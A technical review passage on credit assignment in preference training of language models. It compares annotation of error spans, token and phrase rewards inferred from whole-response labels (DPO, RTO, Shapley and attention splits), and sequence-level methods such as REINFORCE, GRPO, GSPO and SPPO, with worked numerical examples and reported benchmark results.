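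Asking for less detail saves time. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), people marked translation errors as minor or major and then gave an overall score. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 seconds under an older procedure that also required a category for each error. Methods that infer token scores from ordinary whole-response labels don't require people to mark parts of the response.

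### Disagreement about boundaries

Two readers can notice the same mistake and highlight different words. Suppose one marks "Sydney" and the other "The capital is Sydney". *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement by the share of characters that overlap. All 6 characters of the short highlight lie inside the long one, but they cover only 29% of its 21 characters. The F1 score, which combines the two shares, is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though both readers found the same error.

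Real agreement is often lower still. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people who marked errors in summaries reached an F1 of 0.34, which fell to 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately when choosing between whole responses, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers point out that the annotators did not have to mark every fault, so one person might well endorse another's highlights.

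Differences in diligence matter as well as taste. Kocmi and colleagues gave two groups the same instructions, and one marked more than twice as many errors per segment as the other. They also had annotators who used the older procedure repeat their work after two months, and the annotators' new error marks overlapped with their own earlier marks only about 29% of the time.

This kind of disagreement makes it risky to treat unmarked text as a positive example. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each sentence to the share of words a student had marked, so it no longer mattered where the marks were. Even so, agreement between students was only 0.20 on a similar scale, compared with 0.54 for corrections. Training on the marks worked anyway, perhaps because errors that many people notice add up over a data set while personal quirks partly cancel out.

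Fixed units avoid much of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues' workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sentence part was irrelevant or repetitive, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. About half of the sentence parts in the training data had an error, so workers who guessed would have agreed on those only about 50% of the time. The researchers chose their unit sizes based on these results. Larger units make agreement easier but give the learner less precise information about where the fault is.

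AI models can also do the marking at a fraction of the cost. Kasner and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 agreed only moderately with people, though they made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers.

### Faults with no location

Some faults can't be shown by highlighting words. Students in Kreutzer and colleagues' study couldn't mark a missing word or wrong word order, and they asked for a way to do so. When they could choose between marking and correcting, many corrected the sentences that needed insertions or reordering.

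In long answers, omissions may be the most common problem. Wu and colleagues' workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete. They couldn't mark missing information in the answer, so they marked it in the source passages. This works only when a source contains everything the answer should cover. A reward model trained on comparisons between whole answers still scored completeness for each answer as a whole. Without the completeness reward, the language model wrote concise, factual answers that left out relevant information.

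Kocmi and colleagues added a tag for omissions, which shows that something is missing but not where it belongs. They also kept the overall score. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone matched expert ratings less well than the annotators' overall scores did. This may be partly because the formula counts a mistake twice if it affects two words. The formula also leaves out anything that annotators noticed but didn't mark.

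CH-Wang and colleagues' checklist includes complaints such as "lacks depth" and "one-sided", which annotators could attach to a nearby passage. Llama could edit beyond the highlight if necessary. Annotators also ticked reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole, but the rewriting instructions included only the highlights and the reasons attached to them. A response with good paragraphs in a confusing order might therefore stay confusing. The researchers add that fixing one passage at a time can make an intermediate version worse, because the edited passage no longer matches the rest in style or aims.

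Editing can handle omissions and poor structure, since an editor can add or move a sentence, but it is more work. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), trained creative writers highlighted, rewrote and categorized the problems in AI-written paragraphs of about 200 words. Each paragraph took four to six minutes and needed about eight edits.

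## Token and phrase rewards inferred from whole-response labels

Several methods avoid the extra work of marking parts of a response. They keep the ordinary choice between whole responses and have a program calculate finer rewards from it. Suppose a reward model gives a four-token answer a score of 2.0. The training program could place that score in any of these ways:

| Placement | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
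|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Unevenly | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the parts add up to the original score for every answer, and training doesn't discount later rewards, all three placements lead to the same goal. A policy's average total reward is then the average score of its answers, wherever in the answer the program places the score. As before, adding a constant for each prompt makes no difference. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the three placements would instead be worth 1.46, 1.72 and 1.75 at the first token, so the model would gain by earning its reward early.

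Labels on whole responses constrain only the total reward, just as labels on clips constrain only the total across their steps, so they don't determine how to divide that total among tokens or phrases. Dividing it can make credit assignment easier when training the policy, but it adds no information about what people want.

### What changes when rewards come earlier

PPO compares the rewards that arrive from a token onward with the value function's forecast. With λ set to 1, so that nothing fades along the way, each token gets credit for these rewards:

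| Placement | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | From token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Evenly | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unevenly | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With the uneven placement, the third token no longer gets credit for the second token's 1.4. When the whole score comes at the end, only a good forecast can remove that undeserved credit.

Leaving out earlier rewards is safe only if a later token can't change them. Some methods calculate each token's share from the finished answer, so a later token can change the rewards of earlier ones. Suppose a different third token would keep the total at 2.0 but move 1.0 of the second token's share to itself. The rewards from the third token onward would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, and PPO would make that token more likely, although the answer is no better. Keeping the total the same preserves the best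 policy, but doesn't guarantee that every update moves toward it.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested three ways to distribute the reward model's score within an answer while keeping the total the same. One put the score at the end, one spread it evenly, and one divided it according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation from which the last layer computes the score. The table gives the average reward during training.

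| Task | At the end | Evenly | By attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answers to single requests | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

An even split produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain on single requests, although it contains no information about which tokens matter. It did worse than the ordinary method on film reviews, and the differences on summaries were within the margin of error.

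When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, the ordinary method of putting the score at the end became unstable, while the even split and the attention split both stayed stable. The researchers hadn't searched widely for good settings, so the ordinary method might have stayed stable with better tuning. They also had an AI judge compare answers to single requests, and it preferred the attention-trained model to the ordinary one 69% of the time. They didn't report the same comparison for the even split, so we can't tell from this result how much the attention weights themselves contributed.

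### A reward for each token from DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Its usual derivation treats a whole response as one action, but *From r to Q* derives the same method token by token, which also yields a reward for every token.

The derivation starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to collect as much reward as possible after paying the KL penalty. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the best policy multiplies a response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. A similar rule holds for a single token, except that a token's worth includes whatever can follow it. Call the text so far s, the next token a, and the text after adding it s′. Then

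π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × e^([r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)] / β)

Here π\* is the best policy, π_ref is the frozen starting model and r is the unknown reward for the token. V\*(s) is the value of the text so far if the best policy continues it, after subtracting the KL penalties. It also makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

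β log[π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The next step adds this up over a complete answer. The V\* terms in the middle cancel, as they did for segment regret, and V\* is zero at the end. That leaves

sum of β log-ratios = total reward − V\*(prompt)

Two answers to the same prompt have the same V\*(prompt), which cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one total from the other:

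P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of β log-ratios in A − sum of β log-ratios in B)

DPO replaces π\* with the model it is training and adjusts that model until this formula predicts the labels well. The reward for a token is then β times the logarithm of a ratio: the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The cancellation works only if both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end.

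In an invented example, a model has written "The capital is" in answer to a question about Australia. Training changes the probabilities of the next token as follows, with β set to 1:

| Next token | Reference model | After DPO | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the two answers are otherwise identical and the other probabilities haven't changed, the formula predicts that 91% of labelers will prefer "Canberra".

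The right-hand side of the second equation is the original reward plus potential shaping, with V\* as Φ. If people judge only finished answers, r is zero until the last token. The reward for an earlier token is then V\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is how much the token improved or worsened the answer's prospects. V\* depends on the scores of all the ways the starting model might finish the text, with higher-scoring endings counting for more. So the way DPO divides reward among tokens follows from whole-response scores, including those of many responses that no labeler has seen. The network has to estimate these unseen scores by generalizing from its training pairs.

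A negative token reward doesn't necessarily mark a mistake. In the table, a token drawn from the reference model has an average reward of 0.5 × (−1.61) + 0.4 × 0.69, or about −0.53. *From r to Q* proves that this average is never above zero, because it equals −β times a KL divergence. Even the rewards of preferred answers tend to fall during DPO if the reference model has first learned to imitate those answers. A token is better judged by how its reward compares with the rewards of the alternatives.

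There is little evidence that these rewards find particular errors. *From r to Q* uses a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. In one summary, the poster had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The token rewards singled out both changes and stayed about the same for the rest of the text. Good credit assignment would look like this, but the researchers present it as a qualitative example and don't count how often it happens.

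### Token rewards in PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, used these token rewards to train a second model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains one copy of the language model with DPO and freezes it. PPO then trains another copy. For each token this copy writes, the program calculates

β1 log(π_DPO / π_ref) − β2 log(π / π_ref)

where π is the model that PPO is updating. The first term is the DPO token reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. At the last token, the program can also add the score from an ordinary reward model. Zhong and colleagues included this score to keep answers from becoming extremely long or short.

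They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard, corrected for style. In both benchmarks, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2% | 9.2% |
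| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO with an ordinary score at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO, a reward at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO rewards held back to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO rewards held back to the end of the answer | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO with the DPO rewards subtracted again at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Delaying the same rewards until the end of the answer left their total unchanged but removed most of RTO's advantage over PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and all of it on Arena-Hard.

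The run in the last row tests the invariance argument most directly. It gave each token its DPO reward, then subtracted the sum of those rewards at the last token. Apart from the KL penalty, each answer's total reward therefore equaled the ordinary reward model's score, yet the result was about as good as RTO's. Zhong and colleagues conclude that DPO's rewards help mainly by guiding training along the way, rather than by changing which answers score highest. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less exact because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one, though the larger model should, if anything, have helped PPO.

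RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO leveled off. Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for needing less data. A learer that sees only scores for whole answers may have to try every possible answer to find the best one. If it sees the true reward for each token, it can reject a bad beginning and skip every answer that starts that way. In their example with two possible tokens and answers three tokens long, the number of tries falls from eight to four. But the argument assumes that the learner has the true token rewards. DPO only estimates them from whole-response labels, so the reduction depends on how good the estimates are.

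### Cutting text where the next token is hard to predict

Single tokens may be too small to judge. Many are fragments of words, such as "cod" or "neo", and their contribution depends on later tokens, which a left-to-right reward model hasn't processed yet. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives rewards to phrases, while still using choices between whole responses as labels.

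To find the phrases, their program measures how uncertain the starting model is about each next token, using entropy, which is zero when only one token is possible and grows as more tokens become likely. The program starts a new phrase wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75, which in natural-logarithm units is slightly less than the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens. After "Sierra Nevada mountain", a model can easily predict "range", so the entropy is low and the phrase continues. After a completed thought, many words could follow, so the entropy is usually higher and a new phrase can start.

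A reward model then scores each phrase in the context of the text before it. Yin and colleagues average each answer's phrase rewards and put the averages into the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer's phrases score 3 and 1 and another's score 1, 1 and 1, the averages are 2 and 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the phrase rewards until these predictions fit the labels.

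Openings, middles and endings of answers tend to score differently, so the program adjusts the rewards for position before using them in PPO. It measures how far through the answer each phrase comes, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and fits one curve to the typical reward at each position and another to the typical spread. It then subtracts the typical reward from each phrase's reward and divides the result by the spread. Finally, it divides each phrase's reward evenly among its tokens, so a ten-token phrase with a reward of 2 gives each token 0.2.

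Yin and colleagues compared several units of reward and trained a reward model for each. The table shows their results for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The win rates are again based on AI judges' choices, and only the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
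| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Text between punctuation marks | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Phrase | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Phrase rewards worked best on both benchmarks, including when training began from two other models. For one of those models, which has 8 billion parameters, the Arena-Hard win rate was 30.4% with phrase rewards, 26.0% with token rewards and 18.7% with whole-response rewards. Token rewards beat whole-response rewards on both benchmarks for these two models, so the poor Arena-Hard result for tokens in the table doesn't hold generally.

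The researchers then varied the entropy cutoff. A cutoff of 1.5 split the text into smaller pieces and gave much worse results than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which produced phrases averaging about 10 to 22 tokens. This fits their idea that a unit should express something complete, but the test used only one starting model.

In one example, an answer about earthquakes repeated the same sentence several times. The phrase model gave the repetitions low rewards, but the token model still gave high rewards to some of their tokens. In another example, an answer about Buddhism, the token model sometimes rewarded only a few letters of a word.

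A phrase's reward can be divided among its tokens or given all at once, which provides another test of changing a reward's timing but not its total. When the reward was given all at once, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 31.1% to 26.0%, but the Arena-Hard result rose from 34.0% to 39.1%. Answers also grew about 18% longer on AlpacaEval 2, and the Arena-Hard result is not adjusted for length. Giving every token the phrase's full reward, by contrast, multiplies the total by the number of tokens in the phrase. This led to much shorter answers and a win rate of only 23.0% on Arena-Hard.

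### Learning an average and maximizing a sum

Yin and colleagues predict the labels from the average of an answer's phrase rewards, but PPO maximizes the sum of those rewards. The invariance argument therefore doesn't cover this method, because the phrase rewards don't add up to the quantity used to predict the labels.

The mismatch can change which answer PPO favors. Suppose a short answer has phrases with rewards of 3 and 1, and a longer one adds two more phrases with a reward of 1 each:

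| Rewards | Short: average | Short: sum | Long: average | Long: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 2.0 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Minus 2 per phrase | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

Based on the average phrase reward, 62% of labelers should prefer the short answer in both rows. The sum is higher for the long answer in the first row and for the short answer in the second. Subtracting 2 from every phrase's reward doesn't change the predictions based on the average, so the labels can't show which row is right. The same problem arose with the clumsy robot whose runs could end early.

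Besides keeping training stable, the adjustment for position sets the typical phrase's reward to zero, so an extra phrase raises the total only if it is better than usual for its place. Without any adjustment, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 31.1% to 19.6% and answers became longer. Subtracting one overall average from every phrase also sets a zero point, but the result was no better, at 17.3%, so the differences between early and late phrases evidently matter too.

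Even after the adjustment, a longer response can earn more total reward. Four phrases with a reward of 0.5 each add up to 2, and eight such phrases add up to 4, although the averages are equal and the reward model predicts a tie. In the experiments, models trained on phrase rewards wrote answers only 2% to 16% longer than models trained on whole-response scores.

One could remove the mismatch by dividing each phrase's reward by the number of phrases in the answer, so that the rewards add up to the average. The main experiments don't include this version. The closest one gave the average phrase reward all at once at the end of the answer. Its win rates were 27.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.9% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as with an ordinary whole-response reward model. The full method did better, but it gives rewards earlier and sums them instead of averaging them, so its advantage could come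 from either difference.

Yin and colleagues base their choice of an average on examples from the training data. In one, the prompt asked which trees live longest. One answer named bristlecone pines and gave their age, while the other discussed climate and soil without naming a tree, and labelers chose the first. Yin and colleagues interpret such choices as favoring the answer whose phrases are better on average, and they add that other data may need a different rule. A labeler who rejects a whole answer because of one dangerous sentence, for example, isn't judging by an average. The main experiments don't compare the average with a sum or any other way of combining phrase rewards.

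### Other ways to divide the score

Splitting the reward by attention weights, as Chan and colleagues do, takes almost no extra computing, since the reward model calculates the weights anyway. But attention weights can't be negative, so every token in an answer gets a reward with the same sign. If an answer scores −1 because of one false statement, its true statements get negative rewards too. The weights also depend on the whole finished answer, so later tokens can change the share of the reward that earlier tokens get.

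*RED* (2024) scores the text with an ordinary reward model after each token and sets that token's reward to the change in score. If the score is 0 for the prompt alone and then rises to 0.1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, the four rewards are 0.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to the final score minus the prompt's score. Because the prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt, subtracting it doesn't change the training goal. Each reward also depends only on the text so far. However, the method uses scores for unfinished text, and labelers compared only finished responses.

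Yin and colleagues found that such scores can mislead. When they used a whole-response reward model to reward phrases, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, lower than before training. Their test may be harsher on these scores than *RED*'s method is, because errors in *RED*'s intermediate scores cancel in the total.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer's score among its parts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit. It removes parts of the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and averages how much each part adds over every order in which the parts could be put back. Suppose an answer with two phrases scores 2.0, the first phrase alone scores 1.0, and the second alone scores 0.2. The first phrase adds 1.0 if it is put back before the second and 1.8 if it is put back after it, so its share is the average,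 1.4. The second phrase gets the remaining 0.6.

Shapley values always add up to the full score, and a harmful phrase can get a negative share. But the reward model has to score text with blanks, unlike the responses it learned from. The number of combinations also doubles with each added part, reaching 1,024 for ten phrases. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation and choose tokens, phrases or sentences as the parts, depending on the length of the answer. They report faster training and higher final rewards than when the score is given at the end or split by attention.

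Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue against always dividing the score more finely, because splitting noisy whole-response labels into tokens can amplify the noise. Their method first replaces each sentence with alternatives to see how the score changes. It then uses a bargaining formula to divide the score among the sentences while keeping important ones from getting too little. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In theory, the shares add up to the original score, but the training code uses them to rescale PPO's advantages, within limits, so matching totals don't guarantee that the training goal stays the same.

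In Chen and colleagues' tests, an AI judge preferred their model's answers to those of an attention-trained model 51.5% of the time and preferred the other model's 38.0% of the time; the rest were ties. Their model's lead over one trained with Shapley values was smaller, about 48% to 43%. With aggressive settings, splitting the reward by token alone was more likely to make training unstable early on, while splitting it by sentence stayed comparatively stable.

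### Token rewards can follow the wording

DPO's token rewards have a weakness that better timing can't fix. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes a response's score from the language model's internal representation of the text. An implicit one uses β times the log-ratio of the response's probabilities, which is the sum of DPO's token rewards. Both started from the same language models and learned from the same data with the same loss.

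In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models mostly preferred disagreement in the new wording.

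Raising an answer's reward in an implicit model means raising the probability of its exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability away from "Sure". For single-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that if the internal representations stay fixed, training never changes how an implicit model ranks two words it hasn't seen. For longer answers, their analysis shows that an update can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

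Results were more mixed in larger tests with six language models. The table shows how often each kind of reward model picked the better answer.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
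| Math | Math from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the subject didn't. They did about as well or better when the subject changed, so they don't depend only on familiar words.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model classified 99.3% of the test cases correctly but couldn't produce a single correct route, so recognizing good answers doesn't require being able to write them. In another test, they trained explicit models on the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last one, and that difference didn't explain the gap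 either. Implicit models seem to do worse because they use probabilities as rewards, rather than because they look at unfinished text. Explicit phrase rewards like Yin and colleagues' may therefore avoid the problem, although Razin and colleagues left rewards for intermediate steps to future work.

These tests scored whole responses, not individual tokens. But if the sum of an answer's token rewards ranks a paraphrase wrongly, some of those token rewards must be misleading. RTO could run into this problem during training, because PPO gradually changes the model's wording while the DPO rewards stay fixed. The version of RTO that subtracts the DPO rewards again at the end is partly protected, because a misleading token reward can affect when the model gets its reward, but the ordinary reward model still determines the total. That version performed about as well as full RTO, so the subtraction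 seems to reduce performance little, if at all.

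## Treating the response as one action on purpose

Methods such as RTO try to give each token its own reward. Other researchers argue that language models need little or no credit for single tokens. They give every token in a response the same number, which measures how much better the whole response did than expected. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for mathematical reasoning, where a response can run to thousands of tokens.

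### How one score can teach single tokens

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital four times, and the answers score 4, 1, 3 and 0. The mean is 2.

| Answer | Score | Score minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 4 | +2 |
| The capital is Sydney | 1 | −1 |
| It is Canberra | 3 | +1 |
| It is Sydney | 0 | −2 |

Training pushes the probability of every token in an answer up or down according to the last column. As in the earlier PPO example, harmless words such as "The" get blame in some answers and credit in others. The pushes average out as follows:

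| Token | Pushes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +2, +1 | +1.5 |
| The | +2, −1 | +0.5 |
| It | +1, −2 | −0.5 |
| Sydney | −1, −2 | −1.5 |

"Canberra" gains the most and "Sydney" loses the most, although nobody scored either word. "The" gains a little because the longer answers scored one point higher.

Without subtracting the mean, training would push "Sydney" up by 1 in the second answer. "Canberra" would still become more likely in the long run, because its pushes would be larger and the probabilities must add up to 1, but learning would be noisier. Subtracting the mean for each prompt also removes the constant that preference labels don't determine.

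Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that a shared score works like separate rewards for parts of an answer whenever answers begin with the same words. The two answers that begin "The capital is" have a mean score of 2.5, which is 0.5 above the overall mean. Giving those three words +0.5 in both answers has the same effect as giving them +2 in one and −1 in the other. The proof assumes that training uses each batch of answers for only one update and weights all tokens equally.

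If a 2,000-token solution fails because of one bad step, training gives every token the same penalty, including the tokens in good steps. Other solutions that contain similar steps and succeed have to offset that penalty. Long answers soon differ in wording, so the network also has to generalize across similar steps that are phrased differently. This can work, but it may take many samples.

### Short answers and human preferences

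In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in 2024 that preference training doesn't need to model partial answers. The reward model scores only finished responses, and adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the problem reduces to a contextual bandit. They also expected less noise than in robotics, because a pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, while a robot's policy often starts out random.

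They tested REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It takes the total reward for a response, including the KL penalties, subtracts a baseline, and uses the result to scale the update to every token's probability. Their baseline was the average of all rewards so far in training. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. In the example above, RLOO would multiply the numbers in the last column by 4/3.

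Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods with two that treat each token as an action. Vanilla policy gradient takes the rewards still to come after each token and subtracts a learned forecast of those rewards based on the text so far. PPO adds refinements, including clipping, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to reference answers from the data sets.

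| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

Comparing REINFORCE with vanilla policy gradient is the fairest test of the argument, because both are simple and they differ mainly in whether they model partial answers. REINFORCE was ahead by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, chance could produce gaps of that size, so the results show that ignoring partial answers did no visible harm, but they don't show that it helped.

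PPO's larger deficit is harder to interpret. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote dialogue answers averaging only 17 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, so something besides credit assignment may have gone wrong. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE doesn't show whether modeling partial answers helps either, since neither method models them.

Ahmadian and colleagues also varied PPO's λ. The model earned the most reward at λ = 1, the value that vanilla policy gradient uses. The reward fell steadily as lower values of λ gave more weight to the forecasts for unfinished text.

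These experiments used reward models trained on human preferences, but an AI model judged the final answers. The answers were also short, so credit didn't have to be passed back through many tokens. RTO's gains came on longer chat answers and with a different source of credit, dense rewards computed from preference labels, so they don't directly contradict this result.

### Matching the update to the reward

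Much of the later evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. A program compares a model's final answer with the known solution, or runs its code, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. People don't compare responses in these experiments, so the results are evidence about policy credit assignment but not about how people judge.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, is a popular algorithm for such tasks. Like RLOO, it samples several answers to each prompt and needs no value function. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation and assigns the result to every token in that answer.

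GRPO still works token by token in another way. To save time, training usually splits a large batch of answers into smaller batches and updates the model after each one. By the later updates, the model has changed since it wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by a ratio, its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that this correction fails. Such weights work by averaging over many samples from the same distribution, but each position in an answer supplies only one sampled token. The weights therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make training collapse. They conclude that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward.

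The GSPO algorithm gives the whole answer one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If three tokens have ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0, GRPO weights them by those numbers. GSPO multiplies them to get 1.08, takes the cube root and weights all three tokens by 1.026. It also clips whole answers rather than single tokens. In long answers the token ratios largely average out, so the clipping limits can be very tight. In the experiments, the ratio could fall only 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it before clipping applied.

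Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with a carefully tuned GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. In their training curves, GSPO scored higher on math and programming tests with the same amount of computing and number of prompts. It did so even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, which suggests that many of GRPO's token-level updates were mostly noise.

Part of GSPO's advantage may be specific to the type of model. The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts it used for the same answer had changed, which made token probabilities fluctuate. GRPO, unlike GSPO, needed a special procedure to keep the same experts in use. Since GRPO already gave every token in an answer the same credit, the experiment tests the unit of the update rather than whether tokens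 need separate credit.

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, the Qwen team (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later gave a more favorable account of token-level updates, showing that these approximate the whole-response update when the model has changed little. If two tokens have ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, their product is 1.0302, and adding their changes to 1 gives nearly the same result, 1 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 1.03. For two ratios of 1.5, the product is 2.25 but the sum is only 2. In experiments where the team used each batch for one update, a simple token-level method trained most stably. Reusing batches required both clipping and the procedure for keeping the model's parts fixed. The team left out value functions because it had found no general way to make them reliable.

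### SPPO: predicting only whether a prompt is solvable

SPPO, short for sequence-level PPO, keeps a value function but gives it an easier job. The function reads only the prompt and predicts the chance that the model will solve the problem. The model then writes one answer, and every token gets

advantage = reward − predicted chance of success

If the predicted chance is 0.8, each token of a correct answer gets +0.2 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.8. For a hard problem with a predicted chance of 0.1, the numbers are +0.9 and −0.1. Unexpected successes and failures therefore have the largest effect. The value function learns from the same outcomes, using a loss that penalizes it for giving a low probability to what happened.

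The rest of SPPO is ordinary PPO, including a separate ratio and clipping for each token. SPPO therefore treats the response as one action only when it assigns credit, while GSPO also does so when it calculates the ratio.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning forecasts within the answer. First, PPO's value function is usually as large as the language model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO doesn't need a value function but has to generate several answers per prompt. The second reason is what they call the tail effect. They plotted PPO's forecasts through correct and incorrect solutions, and the two kinds of curve were hard to tell apart until shortly before the end. For correct solutions, the forecast then approached 1 and the advantage vanished. In incorrect ones, the forecast didn't drop at the faulty step.

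A vanishing advantage is appropriate once a solution is nearly certain to succeed, because the remaining tokens should get little credit. The problem is that PPO's forecasts failed to separate good solutions from bad ones earlier, when the important steps occurred.

Wang and colleagues further trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

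| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96% | 52.49% |
| PPO | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| RLOO | 46.15% | 57.02% |
| GRPO, eight answers per prompt | 47.08% | 57.44% |
| SPPO, one answer per prompt | 48.06% | 58.11% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B value function | – | 58.56% |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is small and comes mostly from the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 problems. On the other four sets, the 7B model trained with SPPO did no better than the one trained with GRPO. The speed advantage is more convincing. Wang and colleagues report that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast, because it samples only one answer per prompt. Using the smaller value function also cut memory use by 12.8%.

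To check whether the new loss caused the gains, they used it to train PPO's token-level value function. Performance still collapsed, and they stopped the run after 500 steps. They concluded that the gains came from the shared advantage.

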